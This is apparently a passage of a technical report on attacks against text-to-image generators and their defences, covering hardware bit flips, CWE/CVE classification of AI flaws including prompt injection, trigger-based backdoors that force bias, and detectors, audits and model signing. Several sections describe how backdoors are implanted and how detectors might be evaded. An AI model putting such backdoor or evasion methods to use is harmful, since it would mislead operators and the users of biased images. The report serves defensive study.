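A larger model might help the attacker, though, because it has far more places to look for useful bit flips. Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes up about half a million memory pages with 16-bit weights, compared with 66 for the 8-bit ResNet-20 in ROBBIN's tests. On the A5000 without ECC, GPUThor's rate works out to about 1.4 flips per page. That is near the low end of the range Tol and colleagues list for ordinary memory, which averages from about 1 to 109 flips per page depending on the chip.

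An attacker might be able to use Rowhammer on the computer's main memory instead of the GPU's. If the image generator keeps idle components in main memory, a weight flipped there would go to the GPU with the rest of its component. A GPU that resists Rowhammer would not prevent this, but the attacker would still have to find flips that produce the bias they want.

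## Which of these weaknesses count as vulnerabilities, and how are they classified?

MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the CWE and CVE catalogues. CWE lists types of weakness, while CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lists vulnerabilities in particular products. For example, CWE-502 is the weakness of rebuilding objects from an untrusted file without enough checks. CVE-2026-68771 is a vulnerability of this type in a ComfyUI node, which rebuilt objects from strangers' pickle files.

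Under the CVE definition, as quoted in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), a vulnerability must come from a weakness that someone can exploit, and it must harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of software, firmware, hardware or a service. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign identifiers to vulnerabilities. An identifier lets people discuss a flaw with confidence that they all mean the same one, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024).

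A CVE entry names the affected product, so a company can check whether it uses that product and needs an update. That check won't detect a tampered image model that has no entry.

### MITRE's list for AI products

CWE has had a section on AI since version 4.20, released in April 2026. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* (CWE-1448) is a view, meaning a selection of entries for a particular audience. It contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses in the catalogue at the time.

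The view has two parts. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* (CWE-1446) has four entries, and *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* (CWE-1447) has 16, including path traversal, unsafe deserialization and missing authorization. These add up to more than 17 because three of the AI entries are in both parts. The overlap is odd because CWE-1447 is supposed to hold weaknesses that are also common in software without AI, and one of the shared entries covers bad settings for a generative model, which such software doesn't have.

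The other 13 weaknesses are ordinary software mistakes. MITRE notes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from mistakes found in most kinds of software, and the flaws in ComfyUI and Diffusers fit that description.

None of the 17 entries describes poisoned weights or hardware faults, although the full catalogue covers hardware. MITRE admits that attacks on AI are still difficult to tell apart from the weaknesses behind them. Poisoning a model is an attack, but a CWE entry has to name the mistake that made it possible, such as installing a file without verifying its source.

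According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), the catalogue has since grown to 956 weaknesses in version 5.0, which came out on 28 October. That version also renamed "categories", such as CWE-1446 and CWE-1447, as "groupings".

### Inference parameters, unchecked output and prompt injection

MITRE's *CWE-1434* covers products whose inference parameters cause an unacceptably high rate of wrong or unexpected outputs. It mentions unrealistic images, so a guidance scale that ruins every picture would fit. (It also mentions failure to converge during training, which inference parameters can't cause because they apply only afterwards.)

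In the entry's example, someone has raised a coding assistant's temperature from the default of 1 to 1.5. Temperature controls how random a language model's choices are, and the assistant now recommends more software packages that don't exist. An attacker can guess one of these names, publish a malicious package under it and wait for a programmer to install it.

A garish picture doesn't usually help an attacker go any further. MITRE says bad parameters could introduce a vulnerability if security-critical decisions depend on the results, but such decisions rarely depend on generated images.

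In CWE version 4.18, released in September 2025, MITRE noted that it knew of no clear CVE example of CWE-1434. The note remains in version 5.0. MITRE suggests this may be because reports focus on the damage or on another weakness, or because researchers without access to the source code can't tell that a setting was to blame.

For image generators, another reason is probably that CWE-1434 describes a mistake by the people who configure a product. If an intruder changes the guidance scale, a CVE entry would normally describe the underlying mistake that let the intruder write to the settings. It was also unclear whether insecure settings could receive CVE identifiers. In January 2025, the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the program, listed a proposed vote on allowing identifiers for insecure default configurations as a topic for a future meeting.

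MITRE's *CWE-1426* covers products that don't adequately check a model's output against their security, content or privacy policy. An image service that never inspects its pictures would be an example. The entry is of little use for forced bias, because each biased picture may comply with the policy and the problem is only how often such pictures appear. As of late 2025, MITRE discouraged using CWE-1426 to label real vulnerabilities, because people often misread it and its wording might change.

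MITRE (2024) added prompt injection to the CWE list in version 4.16, as CWE-1427. It classifies prompt injection as a kind of command injection, an older weakness in which a program mixes outside text into a command. This classification places the mistake in the product that builds the prompt. But according to the entry, as reproduced in CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, the model often can't recognise a malicious instruction, so a developer can't rely on more careful prompts to fix the problem.

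The fourth AI entry, CWE-1039, covers recognition systems that misidentify manipulated inputs. The hidden logos that image editors reproduce are a similar problem, but editors make pictures rather than identify what is in them.

### Sorting the attack surfaces

This table classifies the main attack surfaces of an image generator. Where it names an advisory or disclosure, the class follows that notice's description of the flaw. The author chose the other classes and made all the matches with CWE entries.

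| Attack surface | Class | Source of the class | Closest entry in MITRE's AI view |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComfyUI-Manager's settings folder | Missing access control | Advisory, CVE-2025-67303 | CWE-862, missing authorization |
| Generation server open to strangers | Missing access control | Author | CWE-862 |
| Prompt templates and inference parameters that an intruder can edit | Missing access control | Author | CWE-862 |
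| ComfyUI's training-data loader | Unsafe deserialization | Advisory, CVE-2026-68771 | CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data |
| Preview function in ComfyUI-Easy-Use | Path traversal | Advisory, VU#944667 | CWE-22, path traversal |
| ComfyUI-Manager's `config.ini` | Configuration injection | Advisory, CVE-2026-22777 | CWE-116, improper encoding or escaping (a loose fit) |
| Custom code in a model repository | Untrusted code | Advisory, CVE-2026-44513 | CWE-94, code injection (a loose fit) |
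| Weights of a text encoder, denoiser or add-on | Untrusted weights | Author | None |
| Web pages that a prompt-rewriting model reads | Prompt injection | Author | CWE-1427 |
| Replicate's shared request queue | Failure to separate users | Replicate's disclosure | None |
| Cache of unfinished pictures | Failure to separate users | Author | None |
| Loaded weights in memory | Hardware fault | Author | None |

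Some of these could go in more than one class. The preview function, for example, also lacked an access check.

All the flaws with an advisory or disclosure are in the software and networks around the model. Altering the model's weights is the most direct way to force a bias, but no advisory here covers it and MITRE's AI view does not include it.

### Attacks that take several steps

CWE classifies weaknesses individually, but an attacker may need to exploit several in a row. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) groups attack steps by their objective and by the stage at which an attacker can use them. It covers systems that combine several language models with ordinary software, but an image service with a prompt-rewriting model is built in much the same way.

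The objective is the property a step breaks, which can be confidentiality, integrity, safety, availability or authorization. The abstract describes stages in an attack's lifecycle, but the paper itself sorts steps by three levels of attacker. A remote attacker can only send requests, a privileged attacker controls some of the components, and a hardware attacker can exploit the machine itself. The attack advances when a step moves the attacker up a level.

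An outsider who adds a line to ComfyUI-Manager's settings file violates integrity, and the resulting weaker security setting may let them install a malicious extension. With the privileged access this gives them, they can edit the negative prompt to bias the images, which violates integrity again. A defender who blocks the installation prevents this bias even if the settings file is still vulnerable.

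The grouping has some awkward boundaries. Banerjee and colleagues count tampering with a model's weights as an attack on integrity, but replacing the model with an inferior one as an attack on availability, even if the resulting pictures are the same. The levels also don't strictly rank attacks by the access they require. Rowhammer is a hardware attack, but the attacker may need only an ordinary user's rights on the machine.

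### Should a model have its own CVE?

NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that CVEs usually should not be assigned to models. It says most proposed model CVEs describe a flaw in the software around the model, a supply-chain problem such as tampered weights, or a statistical property of the model. It counts bias as a statistical property and says application developers have to deal with it.

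NVIDIA compares a model to a database. In an attack called blind SQL injection, someone extracts a database's contents bit by bit through a poorly secured application. The database is working as designed, so the flaw is in the application that passed on the attacker's queries.

The comparison works well for pickle files, where switching to a safe format removes the danger and leaves the weights unchanged, and fairly well for prompt injection. It works badly for a backdoored denoiser, because the attacker has changed the weights themselves, which correspond to the contents of the database. An application can safely handle a prompt for a president writing a letter and still get the bald president the attacker chose.

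NVIDIA recognises this problem and makes one exception. If an attacker implants a backdoor by poisoning the training data, the resulting weights are a specific file that people can track, so a CVE may be justified. Even then, NVIDIA thinks checking where data and models come from would often work better.

OpenAI (2025), a CVE Numbering Authority for its own products, takes a narrower view in its policy. The policy excludes model behaviour, which OpenAI asks people to report through separate channels. OpenAI assigns CVEs only for exploitable, "important security issues". It doesn't assign them for misconfigurations and generally doesn't for flaws on its own servers.

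That last condition is stricter than the CVE Program's guidance for a pilot in which frontier AI researchers act as numbering authorities. Under that guidance, any public disclosure that meets the program's criteria should get an identifier, whatever its severity.

The CVE Program's position on models is less definite. In January 2025, its AI working group was still drafting one. By October, according to the CVE Board (2025), the group had a draft playbook on when AI flaws should get identifiers, covering issues such as unsafe model loading and prompt injection. The group stressed that most issues arise in applications rather than in models, which is close to NVIDIA's view but leaves room for exceptions. In July, the CVE Program (2026) held a public forum about using AI to find software flaws. None of these documents contains a rule for poisoned weights.

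The forum does point to a practical reason for caution. Participants described a sharp rise in reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms, and some had seen at least a tenfold increase. Reports of biased models would add to the work of handling reports, and checking each one requires generating and labelling hundreds of pictures.

### What the existing CVEs show

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025.

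| Group | Share of all CVEs | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional flaws in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Flaws that involve attacks on AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related | 1.57% | 2,010 |

Two thirds of the AI-related entries are therefore traditional flaws, as NVIDIA's argument would suggest. But this is weak evidence that models themselves rarely have problems, because the catalogue contains only what the numbering authorities accept. If they reject reports about model behaviour, few such problems will be listed, however common they are.

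The percentages are also small enough for sorting errors to matter. Wrongly labelling 0.5% of the unrelated CVEs as attacks on AI would add about 630 false entries, nearly as many as the whole group. Maugeri recommends that future studies use full advisories and other sources as well as CVE entries. The figures cover all kinds of AI, so they don't show how many of the flaws affect image generators.

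### A separate route for harmful behaviour

Cattell and colleagues agree that many reports of bias don't meet the CVE definition, but they conclude that such reports need their own system, which they call coordinated flaw disclosure. Under this system, a flaw is any unexpected model behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope, whether or not an attacker can exploit it.

The system would start from a longer model card, the document where a developer describes a model and its intended uses. Someone who found a flaw would report it to the developer, and an automated check would try to reproduce it. An independent panel would settle disputes. If many people used a model for something its developer hadn't foreseen, that use could become part of the model's official scope.

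They argue that machine learning needs different rules because everyone expects models to make some mistakes. One missed email doesn't mean a spam filter is faulty, and even thousands may not, but an easy way to get any email past it is worth reporting. Similarly, one image of a bald president doesn't show that an image generator is faulty.

Past decisions support their complaint that the existing system handles such cases unevenly. Researchers found a vulnerability in Cylance's malware detector, and CERT published a note about it, but it got no CVE. A flaw that let outsiders copy the machine-learning model in a Proofpoint product was assigned CVE-2019-20634. But the Proofpoint case also fits NVIDIA's view, since the remedy was to reveal less information through the product's interface.

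The proposal has problems, some of which Cattell and colleagues acknowledge. A report of bias can itself be biased, and outsiders may not be able to tell. Customers of a hosted model often can't see which version they are using, so a flaw may be impossible to reproduce after the company changes the model. The paper outlines a future trial but has no results showing that the system works.

### A downloaded generator with an implanted bias

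Suppose an attacker fine-tunes SDXL, as Naseh and colleagues did, so that most of its pictures of a president writing show a bald man in a red tie. The attacker publishes the model in safetensors format under a harmless-sounding name, and a company installs it.

The framework loaded a valid file and ran no hidden code, so it has nothing to fix. The repository also worked as intended when it let a user publish a model. If CVEs were assigned only to frameworks and applications, this model would not get one.

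NVIDIA proposes two tests for whether a model flaw should get a CVE. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. This model has, because forced bias violates integrity as NIST defines it. The second is whether an identifier would help users find and fix a problem specific to this model. It would, because users could look for the file and replace it with the original SDXL.

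This model therefore fits NVIDIA's exception, which covers poisoned training data. It might not have fit if the attacker had edited the weights directly, as in EvilEdit, because no training data would have been poisoned. NVIDIA lists tampered weights among the supply-chain problems it would track without CVEs. This distinction is hard to defend, since the victim gets a specific harmful file either way.

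NVIDIA's exception also requires proof that the change was deliberate. The trigger helps provide it, because a bias that rises sharply only when "president" and "writing" appear together is hard to blame on unbalanced training data, especially if the original model doesn't show it. If the attacker had made people somewhat older in every picture, the publisher could call it an accident or a matter of style. NVIDIA would then probably treat the change as a statistical property, even if it was deliberate.

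Coordinated flaw disclosure handles that case better because nobody has to prove intent. An automated check could run the same prompts through both models, and the panel could compare the results. But the attacker writes the model card. If it lists only "creative portraits" as the model's purpose, portraits that make the president look older or balder aren't obviously outside the model's scope. The panel would need to judge the model against the original model's card, or against what a reasonable user would expect.

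Both systems normally rely on the supplier to confirm and fix the problem, but here the supplier is the attacker. The decision on a CVE could fall to a numbering authority of last resort, which handles flaws that no other authority covers. At the July forum, a speaker from CISA said these authorities depend on suppliers for expertise about their products. For this model, they would need help from the makers of SDXL or from independent researchers.

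An identifier would also have to cover more than one file. Other people may have fine-tuned the tampered model and published their versions under new names. Those versions could still carry the bias, since such backdoors can survive further fine-tuning, but they wouldn't match the original file's checksum. A useful entry would need to list the known versions or describe a test for the bias.

If an intruder put the same model into a hosted service with a policy like OpenAI's, the company running it would generally not assign a CVE for the break-in, because the flaw was on its own servers, and it would treat the biased pictures as model behaviour. Customers couldn't inspect the weights, so they would depend on the company to tell them about the tampering.

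## Would anyone notice a manipulated image generator, and how is tampering detected?

Customers of a hosted image service would have to notice tampering from the pictures. In the closest test, by Huang and colleagues, viewers noticed the gloomier mood but didn't recognise it as an implanted bias. A gloomy mood is vague, though, and people might be better at spotting a recurring brand or red tie.

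A run of similar pictures could also reveal an attack. The model that Naseh and colleagues tampered with produced a bald president in a red tie in 64.6% of its pictures for triggered prompts. If the pictures in a batch of four are independent, all four would show him about 17% of the time, compared with 0.02% for the clean model. A suspicious user could still attribute the similarity to the training data. An attacker who kept the rate at 40% would also reduce the chance of four such pictures in a row to under 3%.

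Biased images might influence even people who don't notice the bias. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) report in *Online images amplify gender bias* that the rise of online images makes gender bias significantly worse, and they cite earlier findings that people process images more quickly, implicitly and memorably than text. Their result makes it more plausible that forced bias could change beliefs, but they studied ordinary online images rather than manipulated generators, so it doesn't show how much effect a particular attack would have.

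*Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* didn't test attacks either, but one of its experiments would be easy to adapt. The researchers showed 130 people in the United States image search results for four jobs that few Americans know: chandler, draper, peruker and lapidary. Some sets had nine men for every woman, and others had equal numbers. Before seeing the images, participants said who they thought was likely to do each job, which lets researchers separate the effect of the pictures from existing beliefs.

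The two kinds of set differ by 40 percentage points in their share of men, which is within the range of 25 to 63 points that Naseh and colleagues produced on triggered prompts. An experiment on forced bias could use pictures from a clean and a tampered model in the same way, and also test whether anyone noticed. But people already have firm ideas about doctors and presidents, so pictures of them might change beliefs less than pictures of perukers.

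### How many pictures does an audit need?

An auditor can count pictures instead of relying on viewers. Suppose an attribute appears in half of the clean model's pictures and an attacker has raised its share to 60%. The auditor wants at most a 5% chance of accusing a clean model and an 80% chance of catching the tampered one. If p₀ is the clean share and p₁ the tampered share, the number of pictures needed is

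n = ((1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

This gives about 194 pictures, if the attack affects every prompt and the auditor knows the clean share exactly. Less convenient assumptions raise the number:

| Situation | Pictures needed |
|---|---|
| Every prompt affected, clean share known | 194 |
| The same, but the labels are right only 90% of the time | 305 |
| The same as the first row, but the auditor must measure the clean share too | 388 from each model |
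| Trigger in 1 of every 1,000 prompts, clean share known | 196 million |

In the last row, the attack still raises the share by ten percentage points on triggered prompts, but by only 0.01 points overall. The number of pictures needed to detect the attack grows with the square of the trigger's rarity, so detecting a trigger that is 1,000 times rarer takes about a million times as many pictures. At three seconds per picture on a graphics card, the first audit takes ten minutes and the last takes nearly 19 years.

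An auditor therefore has to guess which prompts to test. Testing 1,000 suspected triggers separately at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms in a clean model. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the auditor needs a stricter test with about 600 pictures per trigger. Generating all 600,000 pictures would take three weeks on the same card, and the test works only if the real trigger is on the list. If the trigger could be a pair of words, a thousand nouns and a thousand actions form a million pairs, and testing them all would take almost a billion pictures.

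Leakage helps the auditor. The word "professor" alone made the tampered model draw most professors as women, so testing single words would have exposed that backdoor. "Einstein" alone had a much smaller effect, which a single test could detect with about 210 pictures, but only if the auditor thought to count top hats.

One way to detect tampering is to measure how varied the generated pictures are. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* describes a biased model as having a smaller range of outputs, which shrinks further as the bias grows. According to the paper, the reduction should be relatively small when the bias depends on a trigger, so this measure is most likely to miss those attacks.

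### Letting another model decide what to count

OpenBias, a general bias detector, uses a language model to suggest possible biases from captions and a second model to look for them in the pictures. *AutoDebias* reports that Naseh and colleagues found OpenBias struggled to detect implanted bias reliably. *AutoDebias* attributes this to OpenBias being designed for the patterns a model picks up from its training data, while an attacker can choose something much odder, such as a surgeon in a cowboy hat.

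AutoDebias checks for tampering by generating several images from one prompt and using a vision-language model to identify details that keep appearing although the prompt doesn't mention them. The vision-language model also lists alternatives, such as a surgical cap if the doctors in the images always wear bandanas. Detection doesn't require access to the image generator's weights, but someone has to supply a prompt that contains the trigger.

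With ten example pictures, AutoDebias identified implanted biases with an average accuracy of 91.6%, compared with 31.1% for OpenBias. However, the paper lists OpenBias results for only two of the five categories. On those two, AutoDebias scored about 97%.

The test doesn't show how often AutoDebias would wrongly flag a clean model. Human annotators first selected pictures that contained the target bias. The instructions to the vision-language model also state that the pictures must contain biases, so it would probably report some in clean pictures too.

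A filter removes some false alarms by keeping a finding only if the detail appears at least three times and exceeds its expected share by more than 60 percentage points. The filter would also hide weaker attacks. If the expected share of bald presidents in red ties is the clean model's 12.0%, the attack by Naseh and colleagues adds only 53 points. The finding would pass the filter only if at least eight of ten pictures showed the bald president, which would happen about a quarter of the time.

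To remove a bias, AutoDebias retrains the model for 500 steps and rewards pictures that contain the suggested alternatives. This does require the weights. Three vision-language models judged the results for 17 implanted biases:

| Judge | Average bias rate before | Average bias rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 88.4% | 11.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 86.4% | 15.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 90.1% | 20.4% |

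An implanted fedora still appeared in 40% to 60% of the pictures, depending on the judge, although the abstract calls the remaining rates negligible. The judges also disagree widely. For a rival removal method, they put the remaining gender bias at 55%, 0% and 95%. The large average reduction is probably real, but the individual rates are doubtful. The paper also gives no rates for the untampered model, so readers can't tell whether the repaired model has acquired a slant towards the suggested alternatives.

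### Signs of a backdoor inside the denoiser

An auditor with access to the running model can look for a backdoor during image generation. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method that uses cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the picture responds to each token. In an ordinary picture of a dog on a beach, the map for "dog" differs from the map for "beach". When the prompt contains a trigger, the trigger tends to dominate, and the maps for all the tokens look alike.

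The simpler version of T2IShield measures how far the maps differ from their average:

F = (1/L) × Σ‖M_i − M̄‖

Here L is the number of tokens, M_i is the map for token i, and M̄ is the average map. The method flags a prompt if F is below 2.5. A second version trains a classifier on how the maps vary together. Both need access to the model's internals.

Wang and colleagues tested T2IShield on Rickrolling and on Villan Diffusion, an attack that hides its backdoor in a LoRA add-on. The classifier version caught 95% of the prompts with a Villan Diffusion trigger, but only 80.2% of the prompts it flagged contained one. If half of the prompts in that test were clean, it wrongly flagged nearly a quarter of the clean ones. On a service where one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger, that error rate would produce more than 200 false alarms for every real detection.

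T2IShield can check a flagged prompt for a trigger by splitting the prompt in half and generating an image from each half. If a half still produces the attacker's image, it contains the trigger, and the method keeps splitting it until one token is left. If neither half produces that image, the method treats the flag as a false alarm. For the triggers it located, editing the text encoder to cancel them reduced the attack success rate from 97% to 1%.

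This search suits attacks where a Cyrillic letter triggers an entirely different picture. It would probably miss an attack triggered by "president" and "writing" together, because a cut can separate the two words. The search also relies on the attacker's picture being recognisably different, but a biased picture of a president looks much like an ordinary one.

The same team later retested the method against newer attacks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, report these F1 scores, which combine the share of triggers caught with the share of alarms that are correct:

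| Detector | Rickrolling | Villan Diffusion | EvilEdit | IBA | BadT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, simple version | 96.9% | 80.0% | 7.8% | 0.7% | 22.2% |
| T2IShield, classifier | 97.6% | 88.0% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| UFID | 81.8% | 65.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Dynamic Attention Analysis | 99.0% | 96.5% | 74.8% | 66.7% | 60.5% |

T2IShield still worked on the two attacks in its original test but almost completely missed the other three. IBA uses word order as its trigger and was designed to leave fewer of the traces that earlier detectors use. UFID, which needs only the finished pictures, makes 15 variations of a prompt and flags the prompt if the resulting pictures are too similar. It failed on the same three attacks.

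Dynamic Attention Analysis tracks the attention map of the token that marks the end of the prompt. In prompts that contain a trigger, this map usually changes more slowly than the maps of the other tokens. The check uses only the first six generation steps and takes about 0.4 seconds, compared with 47 seconds for UFID.

Its last two scores are less impressive than they look, because a detector that flags every prompt would score 66.7% in a test with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts. A better threshold would help with IBA, where a random triggered prompt looks more suspicious than a random clean one 97.5% of the time. For BadT2I, the figure is 61.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

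### Consistency from one step to the next

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, use the denoiser's noise predictions instead of its attention maps. With an ordinary prompt, the predictions at neighbouring steps are similar. With a trigger, they found that the prediction jumps at certain steps as the backdoor pulls the picture towards the attacker's target. The detector computes

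d_t = average of (e_t − e_(t−1))²

where e_t is the noise prediction at step t and the average covers all its numbers. From 500 clean prompts, it learns the usual mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of this difference. It flags a prompt if d_t exceeds μ_t + k_t σ_t at any step it checks. The factor k_t runs from 2.5 at the noisy early steps to 6 at the steadier later ones, which reduces false alarms.

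The service provider has to hand over the predictions but can keep the weights secret. This is a sensible compromise when the provider is a victim, but a provider who biased the model deliberately could send the auditor predictions from a clean copy.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the detector's average accuracy was 86.1% across five attacks, compared with 56.5% for the better version of T2IShield. The detector reached 96.2% on Villan Diffusion but only 74.4% on EvilEdit. On SDXL, its accuracy on EvilEdit fell to 66.4%, while guessing would give 50%. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the researchers had to replace the noise predictions with changes in the latent, and accuracy was 77% and 85% on the two forms of BadT2I they tested.

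The paper does not give a separate false-alarm rate. In its EvilEdit test, the triggered prompts all mention a "beautiful dog" and the clean ones contain no dogs. The test therefore does not show whether an ordinary request for a dog would pass without being flagged, which an auditor would need to know.

Wang, Gu and colleagues tried to defeat their own detector. Training the backdoor to keep neighbouring predictions similar made it harder to detect but visibly damaged the pictures. Restricting the backdoor to the last 40% of the denoising process, which the detector doesn't check, made the attack fail completely. These results suggest that trying to evade the detector either degrades the pictures or stops the attack from working, at least for the large changes they tested.

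Their repair method starts from one flagged prompt. A language model writes 100 longer prompts that contain it word for word, and a reference model generates the images those prompts should produce. The tampered model then trains on these images, but only for the steps where the backdoor is active. This takes about three minutes on a data-centre GPU and doesn't require finding the trigger.

Across four attacks, the average success rate fell from 84.9% to 1.5%. The average quality score for clean prompts barely changed, with FID going from 42.9 to 42.4, because a considerable improvement after one attack offset declines after the other three. After EvilEdit, for example, FID worsened from 36.3 to 44.4.

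The attacks in these tests insert a patch, replace the whole picture or swap one object for another. Wang, Gu and colleagues note that detection is harder when the attacker's target fills only part of the picture. Making a president bald also changes only part of the picture, and the result still fits the prompt, so it may disturb the denoising even less. An operator therefore can't judge from the accuracies above how well the detector would catch forced bias.

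### Comparing the model with a trusted copy

An operator who has kept a clean copy of the model can run the same prompts through it and the deployed model. With the same starting noise, settings, hardware and software, identical pipelines should produce the same or nearly the same picture.

This removes most of the randomness that makes audits require so many pictures. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains a backdoor's trigger, and the backdoor changes every picture made from those prompts and no others. A random sample of about 3,000 prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one with the trigger, and a single clear difference is enough to start an investigation. The operator needs about 6,000 pictures, half from each model, instead of 196 million.

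Many attacks would show up sooner, because they also slightly change how the model processes prompts without the trigger. For example, EvilEdit shifts every embedding that overlaps with its trigger, so an ordinary prompt can reveal the edit even if the picture looks fine. FameBias acts only on chosen words, so detecting it would require the larger sample.

The comparison can also show which component has changed. The operator first checks whether both systems send the same text to the encoder, since an altered template or prompt-rewriting model would change it. If the text matches but the embeddings differ, the cause is in the text encoder or a module after it. If the embeddings match, the operator can give both denoisers the same latent and compare their predictions. If the predictions match but the resulting latents differ, the likely cause is the guidance calculation or the scheduler.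 If the final latents match but the pictures differ, the cause is in the decoder or a later step that alters the picture.

Differences can also arise without tampering. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. In the usual 16-bit format, the numbers just above 2,048 are two apart, so adding 1 to 2,048 and then adding another 1 still gives 2,048. Adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Different graphics cards and software versions may add the same numbers in different orders. Each denoising step starts from the previous result, so a tiny difference can grow until a hand or a background object changes.

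The same seed, the number from which a program generates its random noise, can also produce different noise on a CPU and on a graphics card. The operator can avoid this by saving the starting noise and giving it to both systems. If the scheduler adds fresh noise at each step, the operator has to save and share that noise too.

The settings have to match too. Backdoor Sentinel's detector became much less accurate when its clean baseline used a guidance scale of 7.5 and the pictures were generated with another value, but it stayed accurate when the baseline matched. Similarly, if an operator compares a model with a clean copy run at the default guidance scale, a customer's unusual setting could look like tampering.

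To set a tolerance, the operator can run the clean copy on each kind of machine in use and measure how much the results normally vary. A loose tolerance may hide a small edit, while a strict one will raise an alarm after every driver update. Running both models on the same machine allows a much stricter tolerance, but this test may miss a fault that exists only in the original server's memory.

A company that has fine-tuned SDXL for its own products should use its approved version as the trusted copy, because the public original will differ from the deployed model on almost every prompt. The comparison won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the approved version, since the two models' outputs will match. The test requests also need to look like ordinary traffic, because the attacker may have limited the change to certain visitors, as is possible with the mood module.

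## What protects a deployed model and its configuration?

Comparing pictures takes time, but an operator can often catch a changed file before the generator uses it, usually by checking its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file's contents. A common method, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Changing a single weight in a ten-gigabyte model changes about half of those bits. Nobody knows a practical way to alter a file without changing its SHA-256 hash.

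An intruder who can replace the text encoder can usually also replace a hash stored next to it. A digital signature makes the replacement detectable, because the intruder can't produce a valid signature for the new hash without the publisher's private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

### One signature for the whole folder

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signing program lists every file in the model's folder with its hash. This list is the manifest, M, and the program signs it as a whole:

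M = (name₁, H(file₁)), …, (nameₙ, H(fileₙ))

signature = Sign(private key, M)

The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model's own files. A program verifies the model by checking the signature on the list of file hashes, then hashing every file again and comparing the results. It should also reject any file that isn't in the list, because an added component can contain code. In *Signature verification*, a guide to checking its Granite models, IBM tells users to first make sure they haven't added, removed or modified any files. IBM still calls model signing an experimental feature.

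The manifest can cover configuration files as well as weights. This matters because a wrong scheduler setting can spoil images even when the weights are intact. But prompt templates, negative prompts, ComfyUI workflows and extensions usually come from the operator or other suppliers, so the model publisher's signature doesn't cover them. The operator has to sign those files separately and can use the same tool. In OpenSSF's podcast interview *Signing the Future* (2026), Maruseac explains that the tool treats a model as a collection of files, so it needs almost no change to sign datasets or instruction files for AI agents.

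The operator also has to specify whose signature to accept. Maruseac says several accounts on Hugging Face offer Llama models, but only one belongs to Meta, the real producer. Others belong to security researchers who want to show that a familiar name doesn't prove who made a model. Anyone can produce a valid signature for a tampered model by signing it with their own key. Google (2023) argues that victims could then trace the model to the attacker, but this is less useful if the attacker signed it from a throwaway account. The operator has to specify the version too, because an old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

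If anything fails to match, the server should refuse to load the model. An intruder who corrupts one byte can then take the service offline at its next restart. An outage is usually better than weeks of biased pictures, but the operator needs a clean copy ready.

### Who signs models, and who checks them

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, another model-sharing site, has worked with OpenSSF to create a signature when someone uploads a model and to verify it on Kaggle's side. In July 2026, Maruseac still described automatic checks in frameworks such as PyTorch as a future possibility and said more model hubs and download tools needed to adopt signing. Someone who downloads an image model today may therefore find no signature to check.

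A signature check can miss tampering if the operator checks the wrong copy of the model. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes how to check a model used in a language-model service by downloading it and its signature into a new folder and verifying them there. This shows that the published copy is genuine, but the service runs a separate copy, which it automatically checks only with a simpler internal checksum. An operator who suspects tampering on the server should verify the folder from which the service loads the model.

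Neither Maruseac and colleagues nor NVIDIA reports how long verification takes, but the BridgeHammer researchers' checksum of weights in memory processed about 118 megabytes per second. At that speed, checking a 30-gigabyte model would add a little over four minutes to each start, though a faster program could cut this considerably.

### A signed model can still have a backdoor

A signature shows that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it. A file that already contained a backdoor when it was signed will still pass the check. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' model training by tampering with a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. A signature on the finished model would still have been valid. Similarly, a company that unknowingly fine-tuned a model on the incomplete captions that Naseh and colleagues used would sign it in good faith, even though it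 was biased towards bald presidents.

The next major version of the format should hold more signed statements about a model, such as which model it came from or how it scored on a test. OpenSSF is working on this with the Coalition for Secure AI, whose *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) aims for tamper-proof records of how developers made a model. A record of the source would help an operator find every model descended from a tampered one. A signed test score would help much less, since many backdoors hardly affect ordinary scores. The format isn't settled, and Maruseac points out that under one proposal, which puts each statement on its own line, somebody could delete a line.

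### Weight files without code

Alt and colleagues recommend avoiding pickle where possible and using formats such as safetensors or MessagePack. These formats keep code out of the weight files, but the rest of the model's folder can still contain Python code, so the operator also has to refuse custom code, or review it and include it in the signed manifest.

Converting an old pickle file is risky too, because a converter normally has to load it first. The operator should convert it on an isolated machine that holds no passwords, then copy only the new file to the server.

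### Who can reach the server and write to its files

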